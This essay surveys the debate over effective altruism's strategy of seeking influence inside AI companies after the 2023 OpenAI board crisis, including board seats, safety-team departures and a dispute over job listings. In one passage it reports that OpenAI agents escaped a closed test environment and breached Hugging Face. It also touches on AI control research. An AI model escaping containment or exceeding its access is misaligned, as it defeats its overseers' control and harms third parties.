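In March 2024, commenters on Howard's *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* (2024) discussed what had gone wrong. One complained that the coup story was false but had become people's default explanation, and blamed EA for communicating badly. The same commenter worried that people doing good work at OpenAI now seemed to dislike EA. Another doubted that EA had done anything clearly wrong in a difficult situation. A third had spoken to a couple of OpenAI employees who seemed sincerely frustrated by the board's silence, and thought the silence was an obvious mistake.

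People's views of the damage also depended on what they expected from AI. Those who thought AGI was close were most troubled that EA had helped OpenAI grow. Those who didn't were more likely to regret that AI safety had come to dominate EA's image, so that a boardroom defeat could hurt its unrelated charitable work. All of this rests on impressions, and nobody has shown how much support or money EA lost because of the crisis rather than FTX's collapse.

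A less familiar criticism came from the commenter chinscratch, who wrote in Salter's thread that EA seemed either to flatter OpenAI or to condemn it, with little detailed discussion of the company's technical plans for alignment. Such discussion might have given EA more credibility with the researchers who signed the staff letter, though it would not have saved the board.

### Depending less on individuals

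In *What should the EA/AI safety community change*, Siebe (2024) asked whether Altman's behaviour called for a change of strategy. A commenter, Jason, answered that money, power and fame corrupt people, so a plan that depends on a few people resisting them is unreliable. He thought people of about thirty were especially hard to judge because they had had little time to show how they handled power. He also expected OpenAI's staff to absorb the aims of a profit-seeking partner like Microsoft rather than change it for the better.

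Jason proposed that before a major decision, people should work through what would happen if a central person or close-knit group turned against the plan. For the 2017 grant, this would have meant asking what the board seat would be worth if Altman became an opponent. He conceded that such precautions were hard to take when people wanted to act quickly.

Ben_West, another commenter, asked which of these points anyone had ever denied. He quoted a 2017 post whose writer had found nobody in the AI risk community willing to say that OpenAI, as conceived, was a good idea. People had known that OpenAI's priorities differed from theirs, but many had still thought it was worth working there. Jason replied that people could agree with a principle without giving it enough weight. He thought EA had been too trusting, and pointed out that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, was still advertising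 non-safety jobs at OpenAI in 2021.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano was a former OpenAI researcher and had been one of Open Philanthropy's advisers at the time of the grant. One critic, replying to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He thought the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured the safety community. Others asked why Christiano had never publicly mentioned the non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left OpenAI, though one of them found his explanation reasonable.

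A defender suggested a division of labour in which some people join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, while others stay independent and speak freely. Christiano (2026) has kept some of his public voice, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He also wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify, which fits Jason's advice because it doesn't require them to trust Christiano.

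### Alexander's case for learning little

In January 2024, Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* argued that people should rarely change their beliefs much after a single event, however shocking, because a good forecaster already expects some disasters. If you think a huge terrorist attack will happen about once in fifty years, you should prepare for it beforehand and keep much the same precautions afterward. Similarly, if about 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 have sexually harassed someone, a news story about one of them tells you almost nothing new about the community.

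Alexander, himself an effective altruist, thought the movement had ignored this advice twice. It had learned one set of lessons from FTX and then nearly the opposite set from OpenAI:

| After FTX | After OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof | Don't accuse a chief executive without conclusive proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous and should be careful |
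| In a scandal, stay quiet until a lawyer says to speak | Tell your side of the story immediately |
| Do the right thing and avoid clever scheming | Learn corporate politics or lose |

He agreed that EA had "screwed up both times", but thought good judgement came from studying many cases. People who react as strongly as possible to each failure will alternate between opposite mistakes.

The lessons conflict less when considered alongside their circumstances. Bankman-Fried faced criminal charges, so silence could protect him, while OpenAI's directors needed the support of staff who were asking for reasons. A board strong enough to dismiss a chief executive can also collect evidence carefully first. When bern (2024) shared this part of the essay on the EA Forum, one reader called it an annoying strawman of the criticism EA had faced.

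### How much should one defeat change?

Alexander illustrated his argument with laboratory leaks. Someone might give equal weight to two theories, one in which the chance of a leak causing a pandemic is 33 percent per decade and one in which it is 10 percent. If such a pandemic happens, the first theory becomes about three times as likely as the second. But the person's estimate for the next decade rises only from about 21 percent to 27.5 percent, and anyone who would ban dangerous research at the higher figure should probably ban it at the lower one too.

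The same method works for OpenAI, with invented numbers. Suppose that a board that fires a popular chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors loses 90 percent of the time on a pessimistic theory, and 50 percent of the time on a more hopeful one. Someone who finds the two theories equally likely puts the chance of defeat at 70 percent. After one defeat, the probability of the pessimistic theory rises from 50 percent to about 64 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.70), and the chance of defeat next time rises only slightly, to 76 percent, as Alexander would predict.

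Someone who trusted the bylaws might have been 80 percent sure that formal power usually decides such fights, and given the pessimistic theory the other 20 percent. Under her preferred theory, a board would lose only 10 percent of the time. The table shows how much this board's loss should change her confidence in that theory, and how much it should do so if she also thinks the board made such bad mistakes that it would have lost 80 percent of the time even if her theory was right.

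| | Pessimistic theory, before and after | Chance that a competent board loses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided between the two theories | 50% → 64% | 70% → 76% |
| Trusted the bylaws | 20% → 69% | 26% → 65% |
| Trusted the bylaws, but blames the board's mistakes | 20% → 22% | 26% → 28% |

So Alexander's advice suits people who already expected boards to struggle, but it is bad advice for someone who had relied on the bylaws and thinks the directors did a reasonable job. Someone who accepts the execution critique has learned a lot about these directors but very little about boards in general.

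These calculations also leave out most of what happened, because they treat the crisis as a single win or loss. How the staff, Microsoft and even the board's own sources behaved is better evidence of who holds power in an AI company than the result alone. Alexander's best examples, such as mass shootings, also have a long record behind them. There was no comparable record of AI company boards firing their chief executives, so the first case was bound to be more informative than one that followed many others.

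Alexander's essay allows for much of this. He wrote that an event should change your mind if it exposes a deeper flaw in your picture of the world, or if you had thought it almost impossible. He also gave an example: if your spouse cheats at the first opportunity, you should expect them to cheat again. That exception applies far better to Altman, who still runs OpenAI, than to technology executives in general.

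His most important exception concerns coordination. He argued that the #MeToo campaign happened because the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein showed people who already opposed sexual abuse that others would now support them, not because Hollywood insiders had just discovered that the abuse existed. Similarly, someone who had always doubted that AI companies could restrain themselves might learn little from the OpenAI crisis but still be right to see it as the best moment to campaign for outside controls.

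## Did the crisis discredit influence from inside AI companies?

In December 2023, an anonymous forum post, *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, tried to start a small campaign against OpenAI. The writer, whose job was to be a friendly face of AI safety, thought advocates had been too friendly to AI companies, especially OpenAI. They had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade winning its goodwill, and had avoided useful actions that might look hostile. The writer concluded that advocates "were wrong" to believe, as they had throughout this period, that board seats would give them influence.

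The writer noticed that Altman, Nadella and OpenAI's employees all got a say in the settlement partly because each could do damage if ignored. Advocates who always cooperated had no such leverage. The writer suggested an open letter about Altman's conduct, a paid investigation of the allegations against him, and pressure on officials to scrutinize OpenAI and Microsoft more closely. Advocates could also have awkward private conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter. But the writer still wanted cooperation to come first.

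A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further. EA had spent years defending "engagement" with the industry as a way to be present when companies made decisions. The commenter thought this era might now be over and that EA needed a more confrontational and political strategy. They also thought engagement confused the public, who couldn't see why people who feared extinction from AI would work for the companies building it.

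Others thought even gentle pushback was unwise. One warned that two senior members of the movement had just lost to Altman, and that advocates should pick easier fights. Another answered that the two had lost inside a company full of people with money and careers at stake, and that politicians would have different incentives. On LessWrong, commenters objected that nobody yet knew why the board had acted, so it was too soon to say that safety at OpenAI had got worse. The objection was fair in December 2023 but became much harder to defend over the following year.

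### The departures of 2024

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI, and that Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned immediately afterwards. That Friday, according to Fortune, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Six months earlier, he had publicly called for the board to resign.

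OpenAI then closed the team, which still had about 25 members. The company said its other research teams would absorb the work and that this had begun some weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023, but Fortune reported that it never kept the promise. Because OpenAI's total computing power was growing fast, keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of it every year.

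Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI were still at the company. The co-founder John Schulman was among those who had left. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He had doubts before the board crisis, but said the crisis "sort of sealed the deal" for him.

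Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate, and not everyone left in protest. OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for leaking information. Kokotajlo also said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, as its head, Miles Brundage, left to do independent policy research. The company moved the other members to new teams and said it fully supported Brundage's decision, NBC DFW reported. One member, Rosie Campbell, chose to leave instead, and testified for Musk's side in May 2026. The two teams closed five months apart, each at about the time its leaders resigned. The Mendocino Voice's report on Campbell's testimony makes the closures look like a single purge by placing both at the end of 2024.

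Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more interested in products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. When her team closed, she could have looked for another job at the company but saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

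Her testimony is good evidence that safety work lost ground at OpenAI, but it does not show that the board's defeat caused this. Leike's complaints also went back some time. Competition and the success of ChatGPT would have pulled the company towards products under the old board too, though perhaps more slowly.

### Buying a board seat

Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety and to teach its own staff about AI research. It planned to review after three years whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Someone at the foundation has reportedly said that the partnership led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements rule out describing them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the grant met the foundation's own standard.

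*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017) argued at the time that the grant money meant little to OpenAI and that the foundation really got the seat in exchange for its endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone could see which project it favoured. He probably underrated the money. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was about a third of its budget, although its founders had pledged far more. But he was right that the foundation was also giving its endorsement. Endorsement is harder to take back than funding, because a foundation that stops funding a company after three years can't recall the researchers who joined because the grant made the company look responsible.

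If you count Toner's time as well as Karnofsky's, the $30 million grant bought a voice on the board from March 2017 to November 2023, at about $4.5 million a year. That influence ended just when the funders most wanted to use it, but this doesn't prove the grant was a bad bet in 2017. If Altman had stayed out, the grant might now look like one of the best bargains in philanthropy, even though the original decision would have been no wiser.

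The rising price of a board seat matters more here than the crisis. By late 2023 investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and no foundation could expect to get a seat at a company of that size for $30 million. A funder could still try this with a young company. The lesson from OpenAI would be to ask what happens to the seat once the company no longer needs the money, and to get permission to publish what the funder achieved through it.

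### Holding a board seat

The crisis did the most damage to influence through board seats. Safety-minded directors were supposed to have the final say in an emergency, but when the directors used their strongest power and fired the CEO, they had to reverse the decision within five days.

Directors also ask questions, read safety reports and press for more research, and losing one vote would not make that work worthless. But if Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, as Toner alleges, that work suffers too, because a director who has been misled about how a company tests its models will give poor advice about testing them.

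Toner and McCauley could tell the public and a jury what they had seen because they had sat on OpenAI's board. Outsiders would know far less about the company if the two had never joined. This is a real benefit of holding a board seat, but an odd reason to seek one, since it came mostly after their defeat.

Karnofsky, who held the first seat, has become less hopeful about unusual governance. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he had once been "desperate" for something solid to do about AI, and that governance had appealed to him because it was hard to undo. He now saw it as a big risk that could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. But he did not call it useless, and described Anthropic's trust as an ongoing experiment.

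### Advising the leaders

An adviser has no vote and depends on leaders who want to listen. Karnofsky visited OpenAI weekly, partly to advise its leaders, and the foundation also hoped to connect the company more closely with research groups worried about AI risk.

Kokotajlo described a more ambitious plan to Goldman. In 2022, he and others hoped that AI companies would study the long-term risks of AGI and promise how they would respond if those risks became serious. Lawmakers could then use these promises as a template. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo was disappointed but not surprised, and called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

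We can learn more about advice from his example than from the boardroom fight. Leaders can agree with an adviser for years while agreement requires little of them, then refuse when a law would hold them to it. A smaller lesson from the crisis, based on Altman's anger at Toner's article, is that insiders who criticise a company in public may lose their access to it.

None of this counts against advice that a company can easily follow. Karnofsky now puts much of his hope in such advice, and wants people to develop safety measures practical enough that companies will adopt them without the fight that larger demands might provoke. If he is right, advisers can make AI somewhat safer at many companies, but they should not expect to talk a company out of releasing a product it badly wants to release.

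### Placing staff

People who took safety jobs at OpenAI hoped to do research that needed a leading company's models and computers, and to be there to object if the company became reckless. These two hopes turned out very differently.

The second hope did badly. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter against the board, and the researchers who later objected to the company's direction mostly left one at a time. Kokotajlo thought that the majority's opinions and people's own incentives decide which views count as reasonable inside a company, so he was not surprised that people at AI companies came to believe that humanity would benefit if their company won the race to AGI. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

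The board's defeat did not make the safety research done inside AI companies any less useful. Goldman pointed out that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers whose main concern was future AGI. Other companies can use these methods too. The weak point was resources, because the Superalignment team's leaders could not make OpenAI provide the computing power it had promised.

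Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He had learned useful things and thought he had "probably made a positive difference", though he wished he had left sooner. After Sutskever and Leike resigned, forum users argued about whether 80,000 Hours should still recommend jobs there. One thought that a company that had gone badly wrong needed more safety-conscious people, and another asked whether this meant everyone who had quit was wrong to leave. Those who quit were not necessarily wrong, since staying may be right for a researcher who still has computing power and can publish, even if leaving is right for a colleague hired to warn the company's leaders.

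### One company, and nothing to compare it with

All the evidence above comes from OpenAI. Two people from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the OpenAI board seat, have since gone to work for Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in its success. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the foundation, joined that November to help write the document describing how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

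In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith thought that frontier AI companies could do some valuable things better than anyone else, but he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing them at significant cost to its business. OpenAI's history closely fits that reservation, because the board, the advisers and the Superalignment team all ran into trouble when safety would have required the company to give up something it wanted. Anthropic's leaders may care more about safety than OpenAI's, and Carlsmith thinks they do, but Anthropic also has very large bills and staff with valuable shares.

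He also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave everyone exposed if it went wrong. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought he was unusually well suited to the job. But the community would repeat part of its mistake with OpenAI if it moved its strategy of seeking influence from inside from one favoured company to another.

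It is even harder to say what OpenAI would have done without safety people inside. Karnofsky said that companies generally want at least someone doing good safety work, so they move other researchers into those jobs when safety staff leave. If 14 safety researchers left and the company replaced them with ten people from other teams, it would lose only four safety researchers, plus whatever skill and conviction the replacements lacked. That makes the departures of 2024 look less alarming. But it also means that the original 14 would have added only about four researchers to what the company would have had anyway, so placing them there achieved less than it seemed to.

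The ten is an invented number. It would be useful to know the real one, and to have a list of the releases that safety staff delayed or changed. Without such records, neither side can use OpenAI's history to show whether the inside strategy did more good than harm. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the strategy could not stop the company's leaders from doing what they were determined to do.

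### What funders did next

Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into AI startups and nonprofits linked to EA, said during the crisis that it showed how fragile voluntary governance schemes were, and that the world should not rely on them.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now spends more on outside scrutiny than it once gave OpenAI. That month it gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy could build this kind of expertise before governments were ready to regulate. He said of AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

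Berger did not present this as a response to November 2023, and the foundation had funded independent safety research long before then, so it is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind. Still, in 2017 the foundation expected to do the most good by getting close to a company's leaders, whereas Berger, its chief executive, now talks about experts whom regulators might one day hire.

OpenAI soon needed such experts itself. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. They probably learned more about the incident than a director would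 have from management's briefings.

Outside scrutiny also has ties to the industry. Coefficient's money has come mostly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but TNW pointed out that the next wave of donations will come largely from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares lost value, the budget for checking on the companies would shrink, possibly just as the companies became more tempted to cut corners. Redwood and METR also had no right to enter OpenAI's offices in July and were there because the company had invited them.

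## What are the arguments for still working inside AI companies?

Funders could respond to the crisis by paying for more outside research. People who wanted a career in AI safety had a harder choice, because many of the jobs were at the companies that worried them. Some found those jobs through 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation. In the summer of 2024, its job board became the main focus of the debate about working at AI companies.

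### The job-board dispute

In July 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. The writer accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need to be unusually good at resisting pressure and at distinguishing useful safety research from work that mostly improved products. The writer argued that a job board can't screen for these skills, so it shouldn't send people there. The writer would have removed Anthropic's jobs too, but thought the case was less clear.

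The writer's reasons were mostly about trust. Besides the broken promise to the Superalignment team and Toner's account of Altman's conduct, the writer pointed to former employees who doubted that OpenAI would handle AGI safely. OpenAI had also pushed departing employees to promise not to criticise the company and made them keep these non-disparagement agreements secret, so outsiders could not take the silence of earlier leavers as a good sign. Altman's departure would have reassured the writer, but a new safety team would not have, since OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

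The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After the resignations that spring, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager's best example was security, because even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is probably safer if it succeeds.

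Critics asked how 80,000 Hours could tell a real safety job from a mislabelled one. The manager largely trusted OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and promised to reconsider if the teams' published research didn't match. The critics thought this was too generous to a company that had broken its word. One guessed that a typical OpenAI "safety" job had a 55 percent chance of having much to do with catastrophic risk and a 25 percent chance of doing more good than harm. Another commenter thought 55 percent was too low, because OpenAI had recently published serious safety research and had mostly not reassigned the researchers who did it.

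Even if the 25 percent figure were right, it would not be enough to decide whether to take the job, because the critic did not estimate how large the good and the harm would be. A job with a 25 percent chance of doing good and a 75 percent chance of doing harm is still worth taking if the good would be more than three times as large as the harm.

Others objected that readers would take a listing as an endorsement even with a disclaimer, especially on a board that called its jobs "handpicked". One argued that anyone able to improve safety at OpenAI had already heard of the company, so the board would mainly persuade undecided people to apply. This argument is good for ambitious safety researchers but weaker for, say, a security engineer at a bank, who may have heard of OpenAI without knowing that it has a job where she could reduce a serious risk.

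80,000 Hours still lists jobs at AI companies, but its advice about them has become much more cautious. In 2023 it told readers that "many roles" at leading AI companies had high potential to reduce risk, and as late as February 2024 one of its staff defended listing jobs there that had nothing to do with safety. In a later note on OpenAI, it recommends almost no jobs at the company, but below the note it lists 30 in safety, policy and security. On its Anthropic page, which lists 38 such jobs, it now accuses all the frontier companies, those building the most capable models, of "gambling with our future". It tells readers to take a safety job at one only if they have a confident case for its impact and have tested that case on other people.

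80,000 Hours' harsh criticism of Anthropic is more credible because the organisation had a reason to hold back. Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. Critics never got OpenAI removed from the 80,000 Hours job board, but 80,000 Hours now agrees with them that nobody should take these jobs on trust. The warnings may not reach everyone, though. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which gets most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and a similar organisation, Probably Good, has advertised an OpenAI safety job as a route to "direct high impact on an important cause".

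### The case for being inside

Whether to advertise a job is a different question from whether anyone should take it. Most of the arguments for taking one appear in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially revised in August 2024. Each rests on two premises:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Some safety research needs the strongest models and a lot of computing power. Companies give these mainly to their own staff. | Some safety researchers should work there. |
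| Cheap precautions | Even a careless company will tolerate safety measures that cost it little. Somebody inside has to build them. | A few committed staff can make a careless company safer. |
| Early warning | Signs of danger appear first in unreleased models. Outsiders rarely see those. | Some insiders should be people who would recognise the danger and speak up. |
| Imitation | AI companies copy one another's safety practices. Their staff design those practices. | Good work at one company makes the others safer. |
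| Replacement | The company will fill the job anyway. The next candidate would probably care less about safety. | Turning the job down makes things worse. |
| Training | Governments need people who understand frontier AI. The companies are among the best places to learn. | A few years inside can pay off later, even if the job itself does little good. |

The argument from access is weakened because the company decides how much access its researchers get, as the Superalignment team found, and who benefits from their findings. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post against joining, adds that researchers who make an important discovery may have signed a binding agreement not to take it outside the company.

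Still, published research can help everyone even if the employer ignores it. One of the harshest critics in the job-board dispute at first thought the chance that OpenAI had any real safety jobs was near zero, but later conceded that it might fund theoretical work others could use. The critic did not concede that OpenAI would slow down for safety. Access is therefore a good reason to work at an AI company for people who can publish, but not for those who mainly hope to change their employer's plans.

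Researchers also have more options outside AI companies than they did in 2023. Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nonprofits can do more for safety than frontier companies. His foundation offers new groups between $200,000 and $2 million before they have any results, and up to $20 million afterwards. It recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research centre led by Geoffrey Irving. Nadeau is trying to recruit founders, so he has reason to promote working outside the companies. Grants can pay for people and computing power, but not for access to models that companies haven't released.

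### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for precautions that take little effort in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company in a great hurry that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers never intended) seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, so all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

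Shlegeris thought ten people working on safety inside an AI company were "much better than zero". Their safety measures would have to require few resources and be easy for everyone else to follow, because the company would drop anything that got in other teams' way. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to build a model that people could safely trust with more of the work. Outsiders could help by designing safety methods that a small team can run on its own.

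In the comments, people disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. At a company with 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1 percent of the research staff. Shlegeris assumed they would get 3 percent of the computing power, because a colleague had argued that managers would approve obviously reasonable projects. A sceptic who drew on experience at Google guessed 0.3 percent, since the company would value this work less than its other research. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, those shares would be worth $300 million and $30 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $20 million limit on Coefficient Giving's ordinary grants to new groups with early results. The sceptic agreed that the ten could do useful safety work with the smaller share.

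The sceptic's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making someone else's job harder, because even a simple safety check means pestering other teams for information. The best exception the sceptic could think of was reviewing, after the fact, how the company's own staff use its AI. Another commenter worried that managers would tire of staff who kept raising misalignment and stop hiring people like them. The company might also hand its most advanced project to a small trusted group, leaving the ten with nothing important to check.

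These objections narrow Shlegeris's claim without refuting it. Ten people might get a few useful checks in place if they were well chosen and had some political skill, but ten ordinary safety researchers might achieve very little.

In Shlegeris's view, one more careful person may do the most good at the company that cares least about safety. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although this depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would carry on the work.

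### Warning outsiders and setting an example

People inside a company may be the first to see signs of danger and still not recognise them. One critic in the job-board dispute described a friend who had joined OpenAI after much soul-searching, convinced that the work was good for alignment. A few months after leaving, the friend was horrified by concerns they had earlier dismissed. Insiders who do recognise a problem may be unable to prove it, because the company can refuse to let them study or publish evidence against it.

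Even 80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference, and that nobody should take a job mainly to change a company's culture. Its more recent *What should you do next?* is more hopeful, crediting current OpenAI employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" by raising concerns about the company's political activities. That shows staff can get a response on some subjects, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop the release of a dangerous model.

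The best example of imitation is Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied the company's precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them. But a company can adopt a policy without being committed to keeping it, and carelessness can spread between companies too. Carlsmith acknowledged complaints that Anthropic had quietly weakened its policy, for example by excluding some employees from its rules against theft of its models. He hadn't studied the changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable, but he saw the possibility of such revisions as a sign that voluntary policies have limits, especially as competition gets fiercer.

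### The next candidate and the next job

The replacement argument can also count against joining. If companies readily replace safety staff, as Karnofsky believes, one person adds little. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, even one who withstood all the pressures of the job.

People also use the replacement argument to excuse harmful work, saying that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours rejects this because a company that offers you a job probably thinks you would do it better than the next candidate, and companies that pay so much and hire so fast are clearly short of talent. If the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. The argument therefore works best for a safety job that would otherwise go to someone much less careful, and it fails for a job making models more capable.

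Some good examples support the argument that working at AI companies trains people for jobs elsewhere. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became the institute's chief scientist before starting Resolution. But we can't tell from these successes how many people planned to move into government and never did.

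Some people extend this argument to jobs that advance AI directly. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only about 1/6,000 to the field. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours thought the skills that person gained would matter far more. The organisation is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify almost any harmful job.

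There may also be too little time left to train. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the job board's manager called it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. Someone who spent three of those years learning at a company would have only two left to use those skills. Government institutes are hiring now and struggle to match the companies' pay, so someone who wants to work in government could often start there. Governments and independent evaluators may also doubt the independence of former employees who still own company shares.

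### Pay, endorsement and the race

People who take these jobs may change their minds for bad reasons. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised an OpenAI job studying catastrophic risks with a $325,000 salary, and employees usually receive shares as well. Colleagues can also influence them. The critic whose friend had left OpenAI compared an employer to someone who keeps standing slightly too close, forcing you to fight, accept the new distance or walk away. An employee who began by asking how much a project would help safety ends up asking whether she can be sure it will never help.

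Carlsmith took Anthropic shares but planned to live so that he would still be comfortable if they lost value. A reader of his essay asked why he had accepted them at all, since he might one day have to judge that further training or release of Claude was unsafe, at great cost to himself. Carlsmith had admitted to "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". His promise to live modestly doesn't remove that risk, and refusing the shares would have reduced it more.

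Carlsmith also worried that joining Anthropic would look like an endorsement, so he published a long account of what his choice did and didn't mean. He gave a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, wrote that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and thought that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build it. One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for not working there. The essay probably made its readers less likely to mistake his job for an endorsement, but few employees can publish thousands of words of reservations, and Anthropic can still point to the hire.

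The most basic objection is that employees help companies build dangerous AI sooner. 80,000 Hours calls this "very powerful" and thinks it applies to the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies, including sales and operations. Safety research can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field.

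Defenders answer that speed is not all that matters, because a careful company in the lead might set better standards and warn governments. They add that slowing research now might only make progress more sudden later, once computing power has grown. Carlsmith thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also argued that its staff could help restrain AI development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. His critics thought he would do more good campaigning for an international treaty, and they may be right about someone with his public reputation. The objection is much weaker for a security engineer, whose work does little to make models more capable.

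### Staying but working badly

*OpenAI employees*, a forum post, proposed a different reason to stay. It appeared in the week that OpenAI agreed to military work which, by the writer's account, Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Others were telling OpenAI's staff to quit, but the writer thought they were only obliged to "stop doing good work". They could ignore bugs, pretend to review AI-written code, sit through pointless meetings and spend their time on office politics. They could blame any problems on a colleague who had recently left, and if OpenAI fired them, other companies would hire them.

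Several readers called this dishonest. One argued that employees let their colleagues believe every day that they are on the same side, and that secretly working against them is a betrayal even if the company deserves it. Another wrote that anyone who thought OpenAI was harming the world could "just do the decent thing and quit", since nothing forced them to stay.

Defenders replied that employees sell their work but not their loyalty, and that OpenAI had broken trust first by abandoning its original mission. They compared the proposal to working to rule, in which staff do only what their contracts require. That comparison fits someone who stops volunteering for extra projects, but not someone who pretends to review code or blames an innocent colleague.

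The plan also has a practical weakness, because the slowdown is secret and the company can't end it by giving employees what they want, as employers usually can when staff work to rule. One commenter added that it might just help a less careful rival win, and that slacking on alignment research would be among the worst things an employee could do. If companies came to expect sabotage from people worried about AI risk, they would also have a good reason not to hire the ten people Shlegeris describes.

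### Conditions for taking the job

People who defend working inside AI companies disagree about which ones are worth joining. 80,000 Hours prefers those that acknowledge catastrophic risks and have teams working on them, and it tells applicants to trust actions that require sacrifice over statements. In older career advice on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky recommended forming your own view of the risks, working for leaders you have confidence in, or both. Shlegeris sees more value in joining a company that takes the risks less seriously. The right answer depends on the job, because writing a company's public statements can do good only if its leaders are trustworthy, while protecting its models from theft can do good under almost any leaders.

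80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other work during the hiring process. It advises people to watch for this, to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI, and to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. On Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Ben Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, also stressed the influence of peers and the need to keep questioning your motives.

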